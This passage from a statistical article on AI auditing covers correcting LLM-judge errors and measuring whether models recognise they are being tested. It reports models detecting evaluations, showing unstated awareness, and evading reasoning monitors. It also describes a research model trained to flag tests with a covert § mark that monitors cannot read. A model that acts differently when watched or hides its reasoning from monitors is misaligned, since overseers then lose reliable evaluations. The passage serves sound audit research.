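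A model can treat users of a dialect differently without identifying their race. OLMo-2, which comes closest to the invented chatbot, never predicted from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. Its outcomes for dialect prompts were 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 times those for standard prompts across the three tasks.

### When the model notices the test

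People or models that detect an audit may behave better than usual. To avoid this, the agencies in the bank study sent only one pair of testers to each branch.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that language models readily recognise some name-swap tests. When they showed a model four copies of one application under names suggesting different races, it always ranked them equal. It did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked in a separate session what the request had been for, the models called both kinds of request a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The ties could mean that the models were fair, that they had recognised a test, or that equal ranks are the obvious answer for otherwise identical applications.

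They therefore based their ranking results on a disguised version, in which the four candidates differed in quality and each race appeared equally often at each level of quality across the whole set. Only 2% of the models' descriptions of this version called the request a fairness test, though these figures record only what models say when asked. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which supplied the applications, takes the simpler precaution of showing the model one application at a time. This hides the comparison, but a model might still recognise a single invented application as a test. Telling the model whether it is being tested would just add another signal.

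### When an auditor needs both

An employer deciding whether to hide applicants' names from its hiring software needs to know how a name affects the software's output. A company checking whether its chatbot works equally well for all its users has to estimate the difference in performance between groups, using a proxy for group membership or a labelled sample.

In American lending law, the effect of a signal is closer to disparate treatment, and the gap is closer to disparate impact. Both the CFPB and the Justice Department have used matched pairs to establish violations of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, although by 2024 neither had brought a small-business case based on them. Matched pairs will probably matter more as evidence if the CFPB's 2026 rule survives in court.

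An auditor who wants to explain a gap needs both methods. If the gap is large and the name has no effect, the cause may be dialect, income or the kind of question people ask, and the auditor can test some of these with further swaps. Matched pairs are still worth running when the gap is zero, because other differences between the groups can hide unequal treatment, as in the rival lender example.

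A name swap can also help to choose a proxy estimator. Suppose 70% of the invented chatbot's users with one set of names belong to group b, compared with 30% of those with another set, and the groups are the same size. If dialect use within each group doesn't vary with the name, the chatbot answers 9.35% of questions wrongly for users with the first set of names and 7.15% for users with the second. The weighted estimator gives a gap of 0.9 points, while the linear estimator gives the true gap of 2.2 / 0.4 = 5.5 points.

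The linear estimator is correct here because names make no difference within a group. A name swap can test part of that assumption by showing whether the chatbot reacts to the name itself, but not whether people with different names write differently. If members of group b with more typical names used the dialect more often, the name swap would still show no effect, but the linear estimate would be too high.

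## When the label comes from an AI judge

Someone auditing a chatbot works from transcripts instead of surnames and addresses, and there are often far too many transcripts for people to read. Auditors usually have another language model, called a judge, read each transcript and decide whether it has the hidden property. For example, a company might ask a judge which conversations involve a user under 18. The judge's verdict then serves as the proxy. Using a judge creates new problems, because different judges can make the same mistakes and a judge's error rates can change whenever the audited model does.

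It is easiest to begin with the share of conversations that involve a minor, before asking how the chatbot treats them.

### Correcting the flagged share

A judge can miss minors, and it can flag adults. If a share θ of conversations involve minors, the share it flags is

w = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, writing about screening tests for disease, solved this equation for θ:

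θ = (w + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% flags 100 of 1,000 conversations. Then θ = 0.05 / 0.45 = 11.1%, or 111 conversations. The judge caught about 56 of these and wrongly flagged 44 of the other 889. The raw count of 100 was close to 111 only because the misses and false alarms nearly cancelled. If no minors had used the chatbot, the judge would still have flagged 5% of conversations.

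Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to language models and add a margin of error. The auditor estimates the error rates from a labelled sample with m₁ conversations that involve minors and m₀ that don't, and then has the judge read n others. The squared standard error is roughly

[w(1 − w)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

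With 10,000 conversations classified by the judge and 100 labelled conversations each with adults and minors, the standard error is 4.5 points. About 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity, because most users are adults and a small change in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. Labelling 155 conversations with adults and 45 with minors instead would lower the standard error to 4.0 points.

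If the auditor could learn the true age of 200 randomly chosen users, counting the minors would have a standard error of only 2.2 points, so there would be no reason to use this judge. In Lee and colleagues' general comparison of the two approaches, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 85% to beat a direct count with the same number of labels. That threshold rises to about 92% when the true share is 11%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

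However, a direct count requires a random sample. The correction also works when minors are over-represented among the labelled cases, provided the judge's error rates are the same in those cases as in the rest.

### When only minimum accuracy is known

After checking a judge on a few hundred cases, an auditor can rarely state its exact error rates, but can often defend a claim that its sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that the true share then satisfies

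max(0, (w + b − 1)/b) ≤ θ ≤ min(1, w/a)

With 10% flagged, a = 50% and b = 95%, the true share lies between 5.3% and 20%. It is 20% if the judge never flags an adult and catches exactly half the minors. It is 5.3% if the judge catches every minor and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. These bounds are sharp for a judge that answers yes or no. The earlier figure of 11.1% comes from treating both minimums as exact, although the judge may be better than either.

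Asking one judge the same question several times gives each transcript a score, such as four flags out of five, and the spread of scores can narrow the range further. In a simulation with five prompts and a true share of 65%, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer assumed that transcripts with the property scored at least 70% on average and the others at most 30%. The overall average score of 56.8% was consistent with a true share of 38.3% to 81.2%. Using the full distribution of scores narrowed this to 47.9% to 78.4%. A share of 80%, for instance, was impossible because even the highest-scoring 80% of transcripts averaged only 69%, below the assumed minimum of 70%.

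### Why agreement between judges is not enough

These ranges depend on a and b, which have to come from outside the unlabelled transcripts. It is tempting to replace them with more judges, on the theory that judges who keep agreeing are probably right. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that this doesn't work. Let r be any pattern of verdicts, such as yes from two models and no from a third. Its frequency is

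P(r) = θ × P(r | property) + (1 − θ) × P(r | no property)

The auditor observes only the left-hand side. Suppose each pattern is equally common with and without the property, so that both probabilities on the right equal P(r). The right-hand side is then θ × P(r) + (1 − θ) × P(r), which equals P(r) for any θ, so every share from 0 to 1 fits the data. Adding prompts or models makes the patterns longer but doesn't change this result.

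For example, three judges might all flag any conversation that mentions homework. They would agree perfectly, but parents and teachers mention homework too, so an auditor can't tell from the verdicts alone how many of the users are children. Assuming that judges flag conversations with minors at least as often as others doesn't help, because the two rates could be equal. More data doesn't help either. Any method whose 95% confidence interval is valid in all these cases must return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

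Statisticians have traditionally escaped this problem by assuming that raters make independent errors once the truth is fixed. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer reject the assumption for language models, which share training data and are sometimes trained on each other's output. Tests on items with known answers support them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of n judges is worth about

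n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.2, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or 2.6.

Using different kinds of judge helps a little. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding a new model helped more than adding a new prompt. The 21 judge configurations were still equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, although the panel beat every individual judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

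### Keep the names with the votes

An auditor who does have labelled cases should record each model's verdict, not just the number of yes votes. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show why with 1,000 chatbot responses. Experts had determined whether each response was toxic, and 65% were. Three older models had also labelled the responses. The table uses each model's measured accuracy as its minimum accuracy.

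| Judge | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Range for the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 79.5% | 87.1% | 49.7–70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 66.2% | 84.9% | 39.1–73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 86.3% | 15.6–78.9% |
| Vote count only (averages) | 43.9% | 60.1% | 86.1% | 34.8–73.1% |

The true share must lie in all three models' ranges, which leaves 49.7% to 70.7%, a width of 21 points. Storing only vote counts nearly doubles the width to 38 points, because a count doesn't distinguish GPT-4's verdicts from Claude-2's. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo flagged a quarter of the responses without Claude-2, while GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 flagged 1% without GPT-4, and both patterns count as two votes. Replacing the measured accuracies with their lower confidence limits widens the range to 28 points when verdicts are stored with the models' names and 48 points when only counts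 are stored.

In this study, the whole gain came from relying on GPT-4, and using the full pattern of agreement didn't narrow the range further. Agreement patterns can help if the auditor has checked them directly. For example, if at least 90% of the responses that two trusted models both flag are toxic, the toxic share must be at least 0.9 times the share they both flag. With repeated prompts, this can require knowing whether the two models answered yes to the same prompts, which separate totals for each model don't show.

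For another 28,194 responses, only vote counts were available, and the range was 55.4% to 100%. Even that range assumes the error rates were the same as in the smaller set. All three models flagged 44% of the larger set but only 18.5% of the smaller one, so the two sets may have been quite different.

### From the share to the behaviour

To find out how often the chatbot shows violent material to minors, the auditor can reverse the question and ask how many of the conversations with violent material involve minors. By Bayes' rule,

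P(Y = 1 | A = a) = P(A = a | Y = 1) × P(Y = 1) / P(A = a)

The logs give P(Y = 1), the share of conversations with violent material. The other two terms on the right are shares of minors. Estimating such shares without trying to classify each case correctly is called quantification. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) uses quantification to measure gaps between groups.

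Suppose the chatbot showed violent material in 40 of the 1,000 conversations, and the judge flagged 11 of those 40 and 89 of the other 960. Correcting the flagged share in each group separately gives 20 minors among the 40 and 91 among the 960. The chatbot therefore showed violent material to 20 of 111 minors (18%) and 20 of 889 adults (about 2%), a gap of 16 points. Using the judge's verdicts without correction would give 11% and 3%, a gap of 8 points.

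This calculation assumes that the judge's error rates are known exactly and don't depend on what the chatbot did. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer extend their bounds to the case where the auditor knows only minimums for the judge's accuracy. They use linear programming to find the largest and smallest gaps among all assignments of the hidden property that fit those minimums. The table applies this method to the invented chatbot.

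| What the auditor knows about the judge | Minors shown violent material | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity, with and without violent material | 18% | +16 |
| At least 50% and 95%, with and without violent material | 5–34% | +1 to +32 |
| At least 50% and 95% over all conversations together | 0–48% | −5 to +48 |

In the last row, the judge's mistakes could all be in the conversations with violent material. The 40 users who saw it could all be minors, including the 29 the judge didn't flag, or they could all be adults. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer note that checking a judge separately within subgroups tightens the bounds. Here, checking it separately for conversations with and without violent material is enough to show that minors saw such material more often.

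### How well quantification works

The thresholded and weighted estimators are the two simplest quantification methods. Fabris and colleagues compared them with more elaborate ones on datasets where the group was known. In one, they hid people's sex and audited a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. In another, they hid race and audited a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. For the columns marked "shifted", they varied the group's share among people with the same prediction, so that it no longer matched the labelled sample. The table gives the average error in the gap, in percentage points.

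| Method | Income, shifted | Reoffending, shifted | Income, no shift | Reoffending, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholding | 38.2 | 54.1 | 12.0 | 35.3 |
| Weighting | 29.9 | 33.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Thresholding with the Rogan–Gladen correction | 10.3 | 49.5 | 8.3 | 38.1 |
| Weighting with a similar correction | 6.1 | 25.2 | 5.5 | 26.5 |
| SLD | 5.5 | 16.9 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Reusing the labelled sample's shares | 39.7 | 34.9 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

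SLD repeatedly re-estimates the group's share and adjusts each person's probability to match. It was the most accurate method under a shift. Without a shift, weighting was nearly exact, because the proxy included every input to the audited model, which satisfies the condition for weighting to be unbiased. But copying the shares from the labelled sample was just as accurate.

The corrections assume that only the group's share changes, while its members look the same to the classifier as before. The experiment created exactly this kind of shift, so it was a favourable test. Even so, the errors were large on the reoffending dataset, which is small and has only six variables from which to infer race.

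### Judges that react to the behaviour

A judge that processes the whole transcript has access to the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages. If the chatbot showed violent material, the judge might label the user an adult, since chatbots are supposed to withhold such material from children. Suppose this lowers the judge's sensitivity to 30% in those conversations. It would then flag 7 of the 40 instead of 11. An auditor who still assumed 50% would estimate 11 minors instead of 20, and would report that the chatbot showed violent material to 11% of minors when the true figure is 18%. If the judge instead treated violent material as a sign of a teenage user, the auditor would overestimate that figure.

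The problem is easy to miss because the behaviour is rare. A random labelled sample of 500 conversations would include only about 20 with violent material, about 10 of them involving minors. The auditor can deliberately label more of these conversations, or show the judge only the user's messages, though those messages may still reveal how the chatbot answered.

Fabris and colleagues normally made separate corrections, training one quantifier on people with a positive prediction and another on people with a negative one. When they used a single quantifier for both, SLD and corrected weighting became much less accurate and sometimes did worse than plain counting. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses a related approach, multicalibration, which adjusts a judge's confidence until it matches human preferences within many groups at once. *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated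 LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) applies multicalibration to estimating shares.

A judge that is more accurate overall can still make estimates of group differences worse. In *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), adding a Gemini model's guesses to recalibrated BISG probabilities raised the share of voters whose race was predicted correctly from 77.4% to 81.4%. But when the researchers used BIRDiE to estimate racial gaps in registration and age, both estimates were further from the truth than with the original BISG. The recalibration alone caused some of this added error.

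### When the audited model changes

A quantifier trained separately on each outcome is specific to the model that produced those outcomes. Fabris and colleagues acknowledge that it needs retraining whenever the audited model is updated.

An auditor who skips this step can mistake a change in the judge's accuracy for a change in the users. Suppose an update stops the chatbot from remarking on users' schoolwork, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 50% to 25%. The share of minors is still 11.1%, but the judge now flags 7.2% of conversations, and the old correction puts the share at 4.9%. The auditor can't detect this error from a single judge's verdicts. With several judges, the auditor can at least check whether the ranges they imply for the share overlap. If one judge's minimums imply 5% to 20% and another's imply 30% to 60%, at least one of the minimums is wrong.

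Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how far a comparison of two models can go wrong when an auditor uses the same judge error rates for both. The hidden property was whether each model had answered an exam question correctly. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for Qwen's answers but only 1.09 for Gemma's, barely above the 1.00 expected from random guessing. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

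Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's accuracy on each model before sharing error rates between them. This check would have caught the biology failure but not the mathematics one. In mathematics, the judge's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two models, and the models were almost equally good. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

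The main alternative is prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, the auditor subtracts the judge's flagged share from the true share in a labelled sample, then adds the difference to the flagged share in the full data. Fiedler used a refined version that relies less on a poor judge. It got the direction right in biology, but with the same judge it overestimated Gemma's lead, putting it at 14.9 points.

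This method also needs labels from the model under audit, and Lee and colleagues show that it fails when the true share differs between the labelled sample and the full data. In the chatbot example, suppose half the labelled conversations involve minors. The judge flags 27.5% of the labelled conversations, which is 22.5 points too few. Adding 22.5 points to the 10% it flags in the full data gives 32.5%, but the true share is 11.1%. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this error as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

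After an update, the safest course is to label a fresh random sample of the new model's transcripts, plus extra cases of the behaviour under audit. Verified accounts can supply some of the labels for a user's age, but labels for whether a model believed it was being tested are much harder to get.

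## How to tell whether a model thinks it is being tested

Auditors cannot directly observe whether a model thinks a prompt is a test, so every measure of evaluation awareness is a proxy. Researchers mainly use four proxies: remarks in the model's reasoning, its answer when asked afterwards, measurements of its internal activity, and the source of the prompt.

The hidden property is also harder to define than race or age. A model may notice halfway through a task that the details don't make sense, so it can be unaware of the test in one turn of a conversation and aware of it in the next. OpenAI has noted that models may treat "evaluation" and "training" as nearly the same thing, or waver between stated beliefs. It also tracks a broader category, metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. A model that obeys an instruction because a monitor might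 catch a violation is metagaming, even if it has no view on whether it is in a test. For the narrower property, let A equal 1 if the model recognises at some point in a run that someone is testing it.

### Remarks in the model's reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor can have another model search this text for remarks about being tested. Companies often report the results in a system card, the safety report they publish with a new model.

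A model's remark about testing is fairly good evidence that it thinks it is being tested, but not proof. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) separates remarks that someone seems to be evaluating the model from remarks that a prompt looks like a test question. A model that notices the format hasn't necessarily concluded that anyone is testing it, since a student might paste an exam question into a chatbot.

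If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is much weaker evidence than if it does, especially for models that don't reason in writing. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites an Apollo Research finding that such models mention tests less than 1% of the time, although they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of being tested.

How often a model remarks on being tested also depends on the test. When Apollo tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, it saw so many of these remarks that it gave no formal assessment of the model's alignment. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of the same model for signs that it would sabotage safety research, and found such remarks in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic published both results in the model's system card.

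Later models don't follow a single trend. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 stated its awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. It described the awareness of another new model, Claude Mythos 5, as significant but "not always verbalized". The trade site Forkast reported that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI then saw more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. In some tests that model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If future models evade monitors better still, a low rate of remarks about being tested will be even weaker evidence that a model is unaware of the test.

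### Answers when asked

AISI also showed models real conversations and its own simulated interactions, one at a time or in pairs, and asked them directly which were evaluations.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognised a single evaluation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picked the evaluation out of a pair when asked | 62% | 72% | 80% |

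From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, remarks about being tested fell by almost four-fifths, while recognition of single evaluations more than tripled. Taken separately, these two measures would lead an auditor to opposite conclusions about whether the newer model was more aware of being tested.

If we ignore false alarms, the two proxies are linked by

share of runs with a remark = share of runs where the model is aware × share of aware runs with a remark

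If the models' answers when asked whether they were being tested match their awareness during the task, Opus 4.5 mentioned its awareness in 88% of aware runs (0.110 / 0.125) and Opus 4.6 in 5% (0.023 / 0.455). If instead the two models are equally likely to mention a test they have recognised, awareness during the task fell by almost four-fifths from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 is just better at working out the answer when asked. Anthropic leans towards the first explanation, partly because its analysis of the model's internal activity found a lot of unstated awareness.

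Li and colleagues treat the rate at which a model identifies tests when asked as an upper limit on awareness, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They treat the rate at which it remarks unprompted that it is being tested as a lower limit. Neither AISI nor Anthropic combines the two rates, but doing so puts awareness between 11.0% and 12.5% for Opus 4.5 and between 2.3% and 45.5% for Opus 4.6, so awareness could have risen or fallen from one model to the next.

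Even the upper limits may be too low. If Opus 4.5 could recognise only 12.5% of evaluations and had to guess in every other pair, it would have picked the right conversation at most 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.5 = 56% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, so it must have detected something in other evaluations too, but not clearly enough to label them as evaluations when it saw them one at a time.

EvalDetectBench, which Li and colleagues released in September 2026, measures how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use. It contains 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. The researchers wrote or adapted 20 questions about where a transcript came from and what it was for. For each model, they chose the set of up to five questions that worked best on 20% of the transcripts. A transcript's score is the share of those questions to which the model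 answers "evaluation".

The reported AUROC, the ranking measure that the CFPB used for BISG, is here the chance that a random evaluation gets a higher score than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. If the scores of evaluations and of real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.89, a cutoff that wrongly flags 20% of real conversations would catch about 81% of evaluations.

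The wording of the question can matter more than the choice of model. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, one covering software and the other a range of professions. When they asked about the motive for the interaction, it answered "evaluation" at most 5% of the time. When they asked where the same transcripts had come from, it gave that answer more than 89% of the time. Both answers are reasonable for a practical task used in a test, but they would put the same run in opposite groups. Questions that suit one model can also work badly for another. Using the fixed set from an earlier study lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08.

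Some of the score reflects writing style. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations with replies written by each of the six. All six judges found Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most realistic, scoring them 0.155 lower on average than the others. Which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. Having the judge rewrite the last few replies didn't fix this. A model can therefore look better at spotting tests because the real conversations in the comparison came from Claude. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations with models from the same family as the one being tested, and offer a partial statistical correction for when there are none.

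Asking a model whether it is being tested also puts the idea of a test into its context. If this raises every score equally, the ranking and the AUROC don't change, which is why Li and colleagues use the AUROC. It is therefore suitable for comparing models, but less useful to an auditor who needs to know which runs to count as aware, because raising every score pushes more runs over any fixed cutoff. Asking also relies on models answering honestly, an assumption that, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has tested.

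### Readings of internal activity

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers often build one by comparing the activations after prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" with those after prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They can then use the probe to score any other prompt without asking the model anything. Probing requires access to the activations, which outside auditors of commercial models usually don't have.

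*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a study from August 2026, built such probes for six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Every model's probe, at its best layer, separated real chats from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7. The researchers then sampled three answers per model to each of 1,000 MASK questions and had GPT-5.4 rate, from 0 to 3, how clearly each answer stated awareness of a test. Depending on the model, between 93.9% and 99.8% of the answers scored 0.

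The probe barely predicted which answers would contain a remark. The correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.19 in any model or layer, and for four of the six models it was no higher than the highest value from a random direction in the activations. But this was a hard test for the probe, because every prompt came from the same benchmark and few answers contained any remark. Pushing the activations of four models towards the test side of the probe made those models state awareness more often, so the two measures are at least somewhat related.

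The AUROC is also weaker evidence than it appears, because MASK questions differ from real chats in topic and style. A probe can use those differences to separate the two whether or not the model thinks it is being tested.

Anthropic applied both proxies to the same conversation turns when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card, gives the overlap between the two.

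| | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Internal signs of awareness only | 6.5% |
| Remark only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Neither | 83.0% |

The model remarked on being tested in only about 4% (0.3 / 6.8) of the turns with clear internal signs of awareness. More surprisingly, the internal readings gave no clear sign in about 73% (0.8 / 1.1) of the turns with a remark. If a remark is good evidence of awareness, the internal method missed most of the easiest cases. The rate also depends on whether turns or whole transcripts are counted. Anthropic found signs of private awareness in about 29% of transcripts, presumably because one suspicious turn is enough to flag a long conversation.

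The same issue affects Anthropic's estimate for Opus 4.6 in a contrived blackmail scenario. Anthropic used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It sampled 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each response and counted the model as aware if the oracle mentioned a test for any of them. This measure gave very high rates of unstated awareness. However, if the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2% of tokens, and these errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% of responses from a model that did not suspect a test.

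Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses a different scale, from 1 to 10. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested seems to have influenced something the model did. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that these figures don't make clear how common awareness is and give little idea of how it changes the model's behaviour.

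The complaint is fair, and the scale causes another problem when comparing behaviour with and without awareness. If the model recognised the test but acted as it would have anyway, the run scores 5 or less, so it would be put in the "unaware" group. The label then depends partly on the behaviour being audited, as it would if a judge labelled a user an adult because the chatbot showed them violent material.

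### The source of the prompt

The simplest proxy is the prompt's source. The auditor assumes that the model thinks it is being tested whenever a prompt comes from a test, and that it doesn't when a prompt comes from a real user. The auditor knows the source for certain, but the source doesn't show what the model believes. The proxy is wrong when the model takes a test for an ordinary request, or when a real request looks like a test to the model, such as one from someone trying to get round its safeguards.

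The second kind of error is common. Donnelly and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and StrongREJECT, a test made up of harmful requests. The model suspected it was being evaluated in 9.5% of the real conversations and 7.5% of the test prompts.

A prompt's source can't indicate whether a model thinks it is being tested when every prompt comes from a safety test. An auditor can instead rate how much each prompt looks like a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applied this check to questions designed to detect changes in a model's behaviour after further training, and found changes at least as large on the most test-like questions as on the others. A rating doesn't establish what the model thinks, because a model can overlook an obvious test or recognise a well-disguised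 one.

### A model that marks its answers

Measuring the error rates of these proxies requires a labelled sample. Donnelly and colleagues came closest to providing one in November 2026. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. A monitor that doesn't know the code can't interpret the sign, but the researchers can use its presence or absence to label every answer.

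The table shows how often the original model mentioned each kind of awareness and how often the trained model used the mark. In the last column, a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) reminded the model that its family of models uses the mark and told it that it was being evaluated.

| Prompts | Original model notices a test question | Original model suspects an evaluation | Mark, no system prompt | Mark, told it is a test |
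|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 34.5% | 0% | 90.8% | 99.9% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 7.5% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 62.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.5% | 14.0% | 0% | 94.3% |
| Agentic Misalignment (a chance to act against an employer) | 4.5% | 13.5% | 0% | 0.4% |

This resembles a labelled sample. The label belongs to an individual answer and comes from the same run, so nobody has to ask the model afterwards. It is stable when the model answers the same prompt again, but it changes with what the model is told about its situation. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the mark appeared in less than 1% of answers on every dataset tested this way, including MMLU.

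But the mark is a proxy, because the model has to both recognise a test and apply what it learned about marking. It mainly tracks one kind of recognition. Across 3,176 prompts, the mark correlated at 0.42 with the original model's remarks about test questions and at −0.09 with its suspicions of being evaluated. On HarmBench, the original model suspected an evaluation in 14% of prompts, but the trained model, run without a system prompt, never used the mark. An auditor who took the missing marks as proof that the model was unaware of being tested would probably be wrong about many of those runs.

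If we assume that the model believes what the system prompt tells it, the last column roughly estimates the mark's sensitivity, which is the share of aware runs it catches. That share is 94% on HarmBench, 62% on WildChat and almost zero in the Agentic Misalignment scenarios. Donnelly and colleagues attribute the last result to the scenarios' format, which is very different from that of the training prompts. Scenarios in which a model acts on its own are among the cases where auditors most want to know about awareness. The 62% could mean that the model often recognised a test without marking it, or that it didn't always believe the system prompt, and we can't tell which from the marks.

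Telling the model that it was deployed had much less effect than telling it that it was not being evaluated. When told it was deployed, the model still marked 98.3% of its MMLU answers. Donnelly and colleagues point out that deployment and evaluation aren't opposites, since someone can evaluate a deployed model. This also matters for probes, because many of them depend on a contrast between the two.

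The researchers then used the mark to test three ways of reading internal activity: linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words the model is likely to produce. They built all three on the original model, so none could have learned what the mark meant, and applied them to the trained model's activations from before any mark appeared. The table gives each method's AUROC for predicting the mark, using the version with the highest median across four datasets.

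| Method | Median | WildChat | Weakest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Activation oracle | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

None was reliable. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a method with an AUROC of 0.72 catches just under half of the marked answers when its cutoff wrongly flags 20% of the unmarked ones. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of ten probes and the best of 22 Jacobian Lens readouts after seeing the results. High scores on a single dataset can also be misleading. In BBH, a set of reasoning problems, the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the mark with an AUROC of 0.97.

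A probe built from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts, the approach used in the August study, had a median of 0.485, no better than guessing. In that study, this kind of probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the suspicion that such probes detect the kind of prompt the model received, not how the model interpreted it.

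The methods may detect awareness despite their poor scores. A working probe for suspicion of an evaluation would still disagree with a mark that mostly follows exam formats. To find out whether this explains the scores, researchers would need marked models that respond to other cues, including suspicious scenarios as well as exam questions. Donnelly and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with other base models and training methods, though each new marked model takes a lot of work to build and check. Its labels would also describe only that model. Training changed both when the marked model mentions tests and what it puts in its answers, so an auditor couldn't assume that error rates measured on it apply to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2.

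## Bounding how a model behaves when it does not think it is being tested

None of the proxies for evaluation awareness is good enough to sort a model's runs into aware and unaware. An auditor can still bound P(Y = 1 | A = 0), the misbehaviour rate in runs where the model never recognises that it is being tested. The arithmetic is the same as for the lender's approval gap.

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 1,000 times. In 100 runs, the model's reasoning mentions a test, and the model never misbehaves. The other 900 runs are silent, meaning the reasoning doesn't mention a test, and the model misbehaves in 20 of them.

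Dropping the 100 transcripts that mention a test gives a rate of 20 / 900 = 2.2%. This is a thresholded estimate that labels the model "unaware" in every run where it doesn't mention a test, so it is biased if the model was aware in some of those runs.

Suppose every remark reflects real awareness, but the model was also aware in 500 of the 900 silent runs and behaved well in all 500. The 20 misbehaviours then all fall in the other 400 runs, so the true rate is 5% and the estimate is 2.8 points too low.

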